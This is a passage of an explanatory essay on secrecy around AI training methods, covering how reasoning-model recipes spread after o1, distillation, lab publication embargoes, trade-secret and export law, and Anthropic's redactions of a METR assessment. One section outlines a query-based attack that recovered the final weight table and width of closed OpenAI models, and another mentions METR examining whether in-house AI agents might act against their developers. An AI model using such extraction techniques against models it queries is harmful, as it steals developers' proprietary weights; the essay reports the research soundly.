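Reasoning models are the closest AI parallel to the cryptographic discoveries, because one company showed what a secret method could do and others then published a method that did much the same. A reasoning model writes out its working, often at length, before it answers. OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first prominent reasoning model, on 12 September 2024 without explaining how it trained the model. On 20 January 2025, two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, announced models of similar ability, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, and described the training in detail.

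The recipes appeared 130 days after OpenAI announced o1. By then, parts of the method may have been at least 14 months old, though outsiders don't know which parts. Reuters had reported in November 2023 on an OpenAI project called Q*, which later reports connected with o1.

### What o1's release gave away

OpenAI disclosed enough about o1 to narrow the search for its training method. It had used reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for good results instead of giving it text to imitate. The model did better with more of this training and with more time to work on a problem. On a hard American school mathematics competition, o1 solved 74% of the problems, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. The announcement also included a few complete samples of the model's working, in which it tried an approach, found a mistake and started again. Users saw only a summary, partly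 because OpenAI wanted to protect its competitive advantage.

OpenAI did not reveal what it rewarded o1 for during training, which problems it used, or whether the model searched through alternative solutions. Earlier research also misled people trying to work out the method. In 2023 OpenAI had reported that grading every step of a solution worked better than grading only the final answer. Many researchers guessed that o1 depended on step-by-step grading, or on the kind of search that chess programs use to explore possible moves. DeepSeek tried both with little success.

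What worked was simpler:

1. The developer gives the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or a programming task with tests.
2. The model writes several complete attempts.
3. The program gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The program compares each reward with those of the other attempts, and shifts the model's weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

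DeepSeek's rule for the comparison is one line:

```
advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards
```

Suppose a model gets two of eight attempts at a problem right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model can solve only some of the time.

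A model can learn to reason without worked examples. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, this way, and its score on the same competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. As training went on, the model wrote longer solutions and checked its work more often. For R1 itself, DeepSeek began with a few thousand worked examples, which made the reasoning easier to read. Moonshot AI trained Kimi k1.5 with a similar method that penalized needlessly long answers. It published the training method but not the weights.

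DeepSeek published its comparison rule in February 2024, seven months before o1. The main thing outsiders did not know was that such a simple reward would work with a good enough starting model and long enough training. They learned from o1's release that reinforcement learning was worth a large investment, much as GCHQ's mathematicians had learned from Ellis's proof that their problem had a solution.

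Rivals also had working models before anyone published the full training method. DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model in November 2024, 69 days after the preview of o1, and Google released one in December. The published method was more useful to people with less hardware. Within days of its publication, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced the effect in a small model that played a number game, using about $30 of computing.

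### Did DeepSeek copy OpenAI?

In late January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In this technique, called distillation, a developer trains a model to imitate a stronger model's answers. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to build competing models this way. When *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned from reasoning copied from OpenAI, but acknowledged that the web pages it had used to train the underlying model contained some answers written by OpenAI's models.

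OpenAI did not publish its evidence at the time, so outsiders could not judge how much copying took place. Copying might explain some of R1's ability, but it poorly explains the training method. A rival could buy o1's answers but not the hidden reasoning that led to them, and R1-Zero learned from rewards for its own attempts. Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's research leaders, had an interest in saying that OpenAI was first but no interest in exaggerating DeepSeek's originality. He said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

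Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, is still a serious problem for a company that wants to keep a method secret, because it can pass on much of the method's benefit without revealing the method. DeepSeek showed this with its own model, R1, by training smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 samples, most of them produced with R1's help. It found that this worked better than applying reinforcement learning directly to a small model. A company that sells access to a model also gives its customers outputs they could use for distillation.

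### How much a training method is worth

A model's pretraining loss is its error in predicting unseen text after pretraining, the first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that this loss doesn't include the effects of later reinforcement learning. That makes it useful for estimating how much reinforcement learning adds.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, used OpenAI's loss figures and Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, the comparison came out like this:

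| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text than the other three, yet it scored well below o3. The jump from GPT-4o to o1 was 15.5 points. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points since January 2026. The two versions of the index may not match exactly, but the reasoning method clearly added more points than closed models' typical lead today.

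The method may not account for all of the acceleration. Epoch AI notes that developers made several changes in the same few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer. One of its four measures, based on a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

Kaplan also wrote that recent growth in capabilities had come mainly from algorithmic progress. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders had generally assumed much more. Kaplan works for a company that sells these models, but the claim does not obviously make the company look good, since it implies that a rival could do a lot with modest hardware.

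"Algorithmic progress" also includes better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and optimizers made it 3.7 times as efficient. A huge collection of carefully filtered text is harder to take to a new job than a formula, but the rules for filtering it may be just as easy to remember.

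Their experiments used at most 10¹⁹ operations, and some ideas help only in much larger runs. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, is one example. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that the older LSTM design would have needed about 6 times as much computation to match it at 10¹⁵ operations and 28 times as much at 10¹⁷. An extrapolation to the scale at which researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017 gives a ratio of 91. A group that can run only small experiments might test an excellent idea and discard it. A company may therefore have reason to hide its results from large experiments even when the ideas themselves are public.

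Large rivals can run those experiments too. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If that is roughly right, a laboratory with equally good staff and a tenth of the compute would progress about 35% as fast. It could still rediscover a rival's secret, but would take nearly three times as long.

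The latest gains seem to come from pretraining again, and outsiders can measure them better than they can explain them. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for the evaluation group METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

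Outsiders cannot tell from OpenAI's published curve how many secret methods contributed to it. The company may have found major new ideas, but gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues instead that it had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research and a stock of unused computing power all at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement, and adds that OpenAI admits its test sample is small, but doubts that this explains the acceleration.

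### What a capability lag can show

Most estimates of how quickly ideas spread in AI measure how quickly models catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Kimi's weights were released, and it had grown by a day each day since because no better open-weight model had come out. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

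Other measures give different gaps between open-weight and closed models. Epoch AI's average since January 2026 is four months. On cybersecurity alone, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matches closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, so public scores may understate the gap.

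DeepSeek's models are close to a natural experiment on how a training method affects the lag. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, 9.8 months behind the closed models. DeepSeek released R1, trained from the same base model, less than four weeks later. Raschka puts R1 130 days behind, which matches the time since OpenAI released the preview of o1. The two estimates use different indices, but reinforcement learning seems to have removed about half of the lag without a new base model.

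The reasoning recipe has been public ever since, and open-weight models are still months behind closed ones. Newer secrets and a shortage of chips may each explain some of the gap. Companies with closed models also have more users. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* suggests they could pull ahead by training directly on user feedback, an advantage a rival would not gain from reading about the technique.

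Other factors make the lag shorter than the time a method stays secret. A company can catch up by distillation without learning the method. Raschka also notes that closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the lag is measured from too late a date. A three-month lag is therefore compatible with a method that leaked in a week and with one that nobody outside has yet discovered.

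A method can also take a long time to show its full effect after it becomes public. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic was slower to get the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning. If so, a leading company needed most of a year after the R1 paper to get the full benefit. But Anthropic had got some of it before then. Kaplan's figures show Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scoring seven points more than its predecessor with almost the same pretraining loss.

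### Whom secrecy delays

The case for keeping methods secret is that a lead of a few months matters more when progress is fast. A company four months ahead would have led by about 0.007 in pretraining loss at OpenAI's old rate of improvement, but would lead by 0.052 at the new rate. An improvement of that size used to take more than two years. Anthropic evidently thinks such information is valuable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, explaining that it could "accelerate other AI developers".

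Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Faster research does not automatically make secrecy more valuable, because if every company works twice as fast, rivals also rediscover a secret in half the time, and the owner's lead in capability stays the same. The lead grows only if the owner speeds up more than its rivals, perhaps because the secret improves the AI that does its research.

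The opposing view is that secrecy barely slows the largest companies and mostly delays everyone else. The case of reasoning models partly supports this, since Google had one within about three months without a published recipe. However, the companies that made the method public were open-weight developers. The Chinese developers have also contributed many methods of their own. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment, lists more than half a dozen that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have published, including ways to use less memory and keep large training runs stable.

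*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) offers a way to compare the two effects. It considers withholding a trained model that both attackers and defenders could use. Each group obtains a substitute at a rate λ per year, through independent work, theft, distillation or a competitor's release. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is exp(−λt), as with the shelf life of a secret. If the model is worth q to the group, releasing it adds q × exp(−λt) to the value the group would be expected to have by then.

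In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for an unreleased model, and ordinary defenders take 1.43 years. After one year, 39% of these attackers and 50% of these defenders would still lack one, so release would help the defenders more if the model were equally useful to both. This does not mean that release is better, because casual attackers have few other routes and would gain almost the full benefit, and because nobody can recall a released model. Each of the four policies Commey compares, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted release, is best under some assumptions.

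The same arithmetic applies to a training method. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival company would take six months on average to find it and a university group would take three years.

| Time since discovery | Rival still without it | University still without it | Relative usefulness at which both gain equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 61% | 92% | 66% |
| 1 year | 14% | 72% | 19% |
| 2 years | 2% | 51% | 4% |

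The last column shows how useful the method must be to the university, relative to its usefulness to the rival, for publication to help both equally. Secrecy holds back the rival for the first few months. After two years it holds back almost no one except the university, and publication would help the university more than the rival even if the method were only a twentieth as useful to it as to the rival.

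Much of the disagreement therefore depends on the time horizon and who has the hardware to use the idea. The reasoning recipe was useful to a university with $30 to spend, but a method that helps only in enormous training runs would not be. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that improves efficiency by 10% in a run of 10²⁰ operations and fourfold in one of 10²⁵. Publishing such a method would mainly help large companies, and keeping it secret would do universities little harm.

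More organisations than policymakers assumed may own enough hardware to use published training methods. After Anthropic disclosed how little computation most of its models had needed, backslashN (2026) argued in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure undermined plans to publish training methods while monitoring the large computing clusters needed to use them. If smaller, unmonitored clusters are enough, a published method could help a covert project. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covered only most of its models and that the strongest might have used more. He estimated that matching the first Claude Fable 5 would still take about 10²⁶ operations, even with the new efficiency gains.

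Commey's calculation assumes that groups find substitutes independently, but DeepSeek and Moonshot AI announced theirs on the same day, after the same hint from OpenAI. Even if a company withholds its training method, showing customers what the model can do can set off a race to rediscover it. To avoid giving that hint, the company would also have to keep the model private and forgo the income from selling access.

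## Publication rules inside AI companies

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. GPT-2 could continue almost any opening with paragraphs of plausible text, and the company feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam. So OpenAI released a technical paper and a model about a twelfth of the full size, but kept back the training code, the training text and the largest model's 1.5 billion weights.

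OpenAI knew that others could reproduce GPT-2. It hoped to limit how many did so at first, and to give the field time to discuss when researchers should publish such work. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI then released three larger versions over nine months, ending with the full model in November. Meanwhile, OpenAI gave four research groups early access under legal agreements. One of the groups studied how terrorists might use the model.

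Some outsiders built their own versions without waiting for OpenAI to release the full model. Two students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a similar model that August, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his own version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI knew of five groups that had reproduced the full model. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that "security through obscurity" could not work once OpenAI had described the model and released a small version.

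OpenAI also searched public forums for signs of misuse and found people discussing it, but they showed little sign of having the skill to do it. Intelligence agencies and other skilled groups would have been much harder to observe. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, had criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. OpenAI's findings partly support this criticism, since the company attributed the talk of misuse to press coverage of its own announcement. The delay may have prevented some harm, but OpenAI could not measure it, just as the NSA could not count the foreign ciphers that stayed weak.

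When OpenAI began selling access to GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report gave test scores and safety findings but left out the model's size and design, the training data and method, and the computing power used. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It planned to share more with outside parties it did not name, who would advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

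Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told *The Verge* that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition for keeping GPT-4's training method secret, and that the company had been wrong to share its research so openly in the past. The safety reason also differed from the one for GPT-2. A customer can misuse GPT-4 without knowing how OpenAI trained it, so keeping the method secret guards only against people who would build a similar model.

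### DeepMind's embargo

Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, went further and delayed whole papers. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI (cited in Nolan, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, 2026). The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Researchers now needed several approvals to publish.

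The review apparently also held back papers for reasons other than protecting valuable methods. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* repeats claims by researchers that DeepMind withheld work that showed Google's models performing poorly or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider research community.

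Nicholas Carlini, who studies how attackers can fool AI models or steal from them, gave a first-hand account when he left DeepMind in March 2025, a month before the newspaper's report. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder, and that he had managed it only by forcing his way through "regardless of what the rules say". He wanted research on security flaws to be open by default, and thought scientific papers should not read like press releases or legal briefs.

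Carlini moved to Anthropic. As he understood its policy, the company did not publish its work on training better models but did publish safety research, because it believed safety should not be a competitive advantage. He admitted that he had received special assurances. He also chose not to describe his disputes at DeepMind, so readers have only his side and little detail. But if he is right, DeepMind's approval process also slowed work on flaws that every developer needs to fix.

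Six months is a long embargo by the standards of AI. If DeepMind had discovered how to train reasoning models on the day OpenAI released its preview of o1, and had embargoed the paper for six months, DeepSeek would have published the method about seven weeks before the embargo ended. DeepMind would have kept the idea from rivals until DeepSeek published, but its researchers would have lost the credit, as Ellis and Cocks did at GCHQ.

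Researchers care about such credit, and stricter rules may drive some of them away. Nolan reports figures from Zeki Data, a company that tracks technical staff. In the second quarter of 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was hiring about two. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules.

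Staff also mentioned low morale, better pay elsewhere and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. Anthropic's ratio in 2025 was 22 to 1, and it does not publish its training methods either. Secrecy about methods therefore can't be enough to put researchers off, though people who joined DeepMind to do open science may have resented a change in the rules.

### How a company loses a trade secret

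In the year before Zeki compiled its figures, 60% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. They took what they knew with them, and the law only partly protects DeepMind against this.

The main US federal law on trade secrets, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, unless others could readily find it out by proper means. The owner does not have to register the secret or describe it to anyone, and protection has no fixed end. But once the information is generally known, it is no longer a trade secret, even if a thief released it, though the owner can still sue the thief.

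The Act prohibits "improper means" such as theft, bribery and breach of a duty of secrecy, but expressly allows reverse engineering and independent discovery. In *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), the Supreme Court gave a reason for tolerating such weak protection. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that if one person did not make a discovery, others probably would before long. He added that using a secret invention in public alerts competitors that a solution exists and may encourage them to look harder for it. The release of o1 in 2024 had much the same effect on competing AI companies.

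Employees may take their general skills to a new job but not their employer's secrets, and it is hard to tell which of the two a training method is. California, where most leading American AI companies are based, enforces almost no agreements against working for a competitor. Britain, where DeepMind has its headquarters, allows reasonable ones. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes senior researchers who had to spend up to a year on paid leave before taking another job. By then, much of what they knew might be public.

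Hiring people who know secrets is not illegal in itself. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that OpenAI had poached employees to get xAI's secrets. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint because it described what departing employees had done but no misconduct by OpenAI itself. The judge allowed xAI to amend the complaint.

**Reverse engineering.** A competitor can buy a machine and take it apart, but it can usually only send questions to a closed AI model. Even the answers can reveal something about the design. A language model ends its calculation with a list of h numbers, called x here, and multiplies it by a fixed table of weights, W, to get a score for every possible next token:

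```
scores = W × x
```

A list may contain 100,000 scores, but they all depend on the same h numbers. If an outsider collects more than h lists, some must be combinations of the others. The outsider can then find h, the model's internal width, by counting the independent lists.

Carlini and colleagues used this idea in 2024, while he was still at DeepMind. For less than $20 in queries, they recovered the whole final table of two older OpenAI models, apart from a mathematical ambiguity that does not affect the width. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo but left it out of the paper at OpenAI's request. This was voluntary prepublication review, with a company instead of the NSA as the reviewer. The attack revealed nothing about how OpenAI had trained the models.

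A rival who independently discovers a method that a company has kept secret can use it and may be able to patent it, although American law gives some protection to businesses that were already using the method.

Stealing a trade secret is a federal crime with a maximum sentence of ten years, or fifteen if the thief means to benefit a foreign government. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned them into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The case depended on records of the copying, which don't exist when a researcher simply remembers a one-page training method.

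### The evidence Anthropic removed

A company can also control what outside reviewers tell the public. For its November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, METR interviewed staff and saw data on training runs and computing power, scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version.

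METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. It published its main conclusions about risk freely, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some omissions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information. Much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore had to rely on METR's judgment about points on which other experts might have disagreed.

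Companies had removed much less from earlier assessments. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. Apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Evidence about the speed of research is probably more useful to competitors, because it can show which investments are producing results.

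Anthropic's August risk report shows how much readers of a public version can miss. In the public version, Anthropic said the speed-up from AI was "not yet" a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

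The public statement was consistent with the private estimate but hid how close that estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold.

In late November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full November report. Pip White, the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White (2026) wrote that the missing information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could speed up other AI developers. She accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off the company was still assessing.

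Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He acknowledged the case for not publishing commercial secrets but said Anthropic could still show them to a committee in confidence. In his view, the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Anthropic's fear of accelerating competitors is consistent with its public position. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called on companies to slow the pace of frontier development, and anyone who thinks progress is dangerously fast has good reason not to help rivals go faster. But a company that cared only about profit would remove the same passages, so readers cannot tell from the redactions which motive matters more.

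Byrne's request is a better test. A parliamentary committee does not train models, so giving it the information could speed up another developer only if the information leaked. White did not mention that risk. Anthropic might reasonably worry about a leak and about the precedent, because METR's access was voluntary and companies might show METR less if they expected legislators to see everything.

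The arrangement Byrne wants has a precedent in the Corson panel, which heard the intelligence agencies' secret evidence in 1982 and reached an independent judgment without publishing that evidence. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as a condition of getting METR's report at all, but wanted Congress to subpoena the full version, a suggestion he credited to the journalist Kelsey Piper.

OpenAI made a different choice that month when it published its record of pretraining loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, acknowledged that the figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but he thought the urgent need to agree on shared safety measures outweighed that concern. He wanted developers to use loss as a common metric for progress, which requires them to disclose it.

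Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, called this "great and rare transparency" for a closed laboratory. The record even included an internal model. Mowshowitz reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thanked the company and added, "More than Anthropic did!" Anthropic soon narrowed the difference by publishing loss figures for its own models in Jared Kaplan's essay on 4 December, the day White refused Byrne's request.

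Neither company explained how it had achieved its results. Publishing a loss curve lets outsiders check how fast a company is progressing without revealing the training method, so it answers part of the objection to secrecy at fairly little risk. It still hints to competitors that more work on pretraining is likely to be worthwhile.

### Company secrecy and government review

The NSA's voluntary review and the patent secrecy order give two government systems to compare with company secrecy.

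| | AI company | NSA's voluntary review | Patent secrecy order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The company's managers | The author, after hearing the NSA's objection | The Commissioner of Patents, at a defence agency's request |
| Standard | Any the company chooses, such as strategic value or benefit to rivals | Harm to national security | Harm to national security |
| Appeal | None that an outsider can use | A panel of five, whose opinion bound nobody | The Secretary of Commerce |
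| Motive | Profit, sometimes combined with fear of misuse or of faster rivals | Protecting American codes and the ability to read foreign messages | Keeping military advantages from foreign governments |
| What outsiders learn | Whatever the company, a contract or a law allows | Approximate numbers of papers and objections; authors could speak freely | The number of orders |

A company has much more power over its researchers than the NSA had over university authors. Managers can refuse permission to publish, and the constitutional limits on prior restraint bind only the government. Researchers agree to the company's rules in exchange for a salary and access to computing power. Inman made this point about corporate sponsors in 1982. A researcher can resign, as Carlini did, but still cannot publish the employer's secrets.

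AI companies, like the NSA, have reviewers who understand the work, but they also have an interest in the outcome. A company that reviews a paper on its own model's failings has its reputation and sales to protect. If the claims about DeepMind are right, this conflict of interest is a more serious problem than the embargo, which only delays the publication of methods, because an embarrassing result may never be published.

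Outsiders know that the NSA objected to two of the first 46 papers it reviewed, but they can't calculate a similar rate for DeepMind. OpenAI listed which details it left out of the GPT-4 report, and METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed evidence. But when a manager stops a paper before submission, readers can't tell that anything was withheld.

Legal scholars raised this problem before the current dispute. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal (2019) argued that proprietary secrecy was one of the main obstacles to holding companies responsible for discriminatory algorithms. Courts had even refused to let defendants see the code of software that produced evidence against them. She thought legislators were unlikely to act soon and proposed relying partly on whistleblowers.

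The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. This protection does not clearly cover an employee who reports a worrying but legal result. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, also protects certain safety staff who report that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

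The Californian law also requires large developers to publish documents about how they manage such risks. Developers may remove trade secrets, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted text for five years. These rules do not cover a voluntary assessment like METR's. Developers must also explain removals only as far as the reasons for secrecy permit, which leaves them much the same discretion the NSA had when it promised authors reasons "to the extent feasible".

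## Export law applied to ideas and training methods

A training method that a company keeps secret remains subject to American export law, so two laboratories with the same method can have different obligations depending on whether they intend to publish it. This has mattered little for AI so far, because no entry on the control lists covers general training methods. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department used the same body of law to cut off foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two AI models.

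### One recipe and one foreign colleague

Suppose an engineer at an AI company in California writes down an unpublished recipe for training a language model, with the optimizer, the step sizes and the rules for filtering text. A colleague from India, who is in the country on a work visa, wants to see it. A lawyer would work out whether the engineer needs a licence roughly as follows:

1. Does the recipe relate to a weapon? If it is for a missile's target-recognition system, it is probably technical data, and the State Department's arms rules apply. A recipe for a general chatbot is not.
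2. If the arms rules don't apply, is it "technology" under the Commerce Department's dual-use rules? These cover information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, whether it is on paper or in someone's head. A training recipe plausibly qualifies.
3. Is it exempt? The company has not published the recipe and does not intend to, so it is neither published information nor fundamental research.
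4. Would the engineer be releasing it? Explaining it at a whiteboard would count. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained in 2016 that potential access does not. If the colleague has permission to open the file but never does, nothing has happened yet.
5. Is the colleague a foreign person? American citizens and permanent residents are not, but someone on a work visa usually is. The conversation is therefore a deemed export to India. If the colleague had since become a Canadian citizen, it would be a deemed export to Canada.
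6. Does this information need a licence for that country? The Commerce Control List has no entry for general training methods, so the answer for India is no. The company could still need a licence to send the recipe to North Korea, for example, or to a foreign military-intelligence agency.

The engineer can go ahead. But suppose BIS now adds the recipe to the list and requires a licence for every country.

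| What the engineer does | Not on the list | On the list, still secret | On the list, then posted online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains it to the Indian colleague | No licence | Licence for India | No licence |
| Emails it to the company's London office | No licence | Licence for Britain | No licence |
| Sends it to a foreign co-author of a paper they intend to publish | No licence | No licence | No licence |
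| Explains a setting that the online version leaves out | No licence | Licence | Licence |

A co-author needs no licence because the dual-use export rules treat a manuscript as published once its author sends it to co-authors, editors or reviewers, intending to make it public if a journal accepts it. The rules explicitly cover algorithms submitted this way.

Oddly, the engineer would need a licence to tell one colleague about the recipe but not to publish it. Publishing would likewise have spared George Davida the secrecy order he received in 1978.

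A university group doing fundamental research is exempt from export controls even before it publishes, in keeping with President Reagan's Directive 189, so it can discuss unfinished results with foreign students. Company research can also qualify, but only if the researchers are free to publish it. A strategic embargo like DeepMind's would probably keep a paper outside the exemption until managers approved its release.

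The arms rules are stricter. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that information enters the "public domain" under those rules only through particular channels, such as bookshops, libraries and university research. Under the dual-use rules, posting it on any website that the public can read is enough. In 2015 the State Department proposed requiring permission before putting technical data in the public domain, but did not adopt the proposal.

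### What the courts have allowed

In May 1978 John Harmon, head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, wrote to the President's science adviser about cryptography and the arms rules. He concluded that the rules were unconstitutional insofar as they required private scientists and mathematicians to get a licence before disclosing cryptographic ideas. In his view, the rules covered far too much harmless information and did not give a researcher who was refused a licence a prompt court hearing where the government would have to justify the refusal.

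Harmon left open the possibility that a narrower system of compulsory review with those safeguards would be constitutional. His opinion undermined Joseph Meyer's threat against the engineers' society, but it also showed officials roughly what a lawful system would need.

In a February 1980 newsletter, the State Department gave up part of its claim, explaining that the rules did not require anyone to submit a paper for review before publishing it in the United States. It still insisted that researchers needed approval before disclosing cryptographic technical data to foreigners in talks or informal discussions, so a mathematician could apparently publish a result in a journal with foreign subscribers but would need approval to explain it to a foreign visitor.

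In 1979 a court stopped an American magazine from publishing an idea. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from unclassified sources and interviews, and *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print his article. The Atomic Energy Act treats such information as secret from the moment it is created and expressly lets the government seek an injunction. Judge Robert Warren granted one in March. He reasoned that the magazine could still publish later if the court had wrongly stopped it, whereas wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war.

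The injunction lasted about six months. Publicity about the case encouraged other people to look for the secret, and on 16 September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter in which Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, gave much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, before an appeals court had ruled on Warren's injunction.

The case is weak support for restricting papers on AI. The government had a statute written for nuclear secrets, evidence of an extreme danger, and a judge who accepted both, but the restriction still failed within months because others rediscovered the information independently. No comparable statute covers training methods.

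The litigation over encryption software is a closer parallel to restrictions on AI research, because it concerned export licences. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, had written a program called Snuffle that turned a freely exportable hash function into a cipher that required an export licence. In 1992 he asked the State Department about publishing the program and a paper explaining it. Officials replied that both needed a licence, and dropped the requirement for the paper only after Bernstein sued in 1995.

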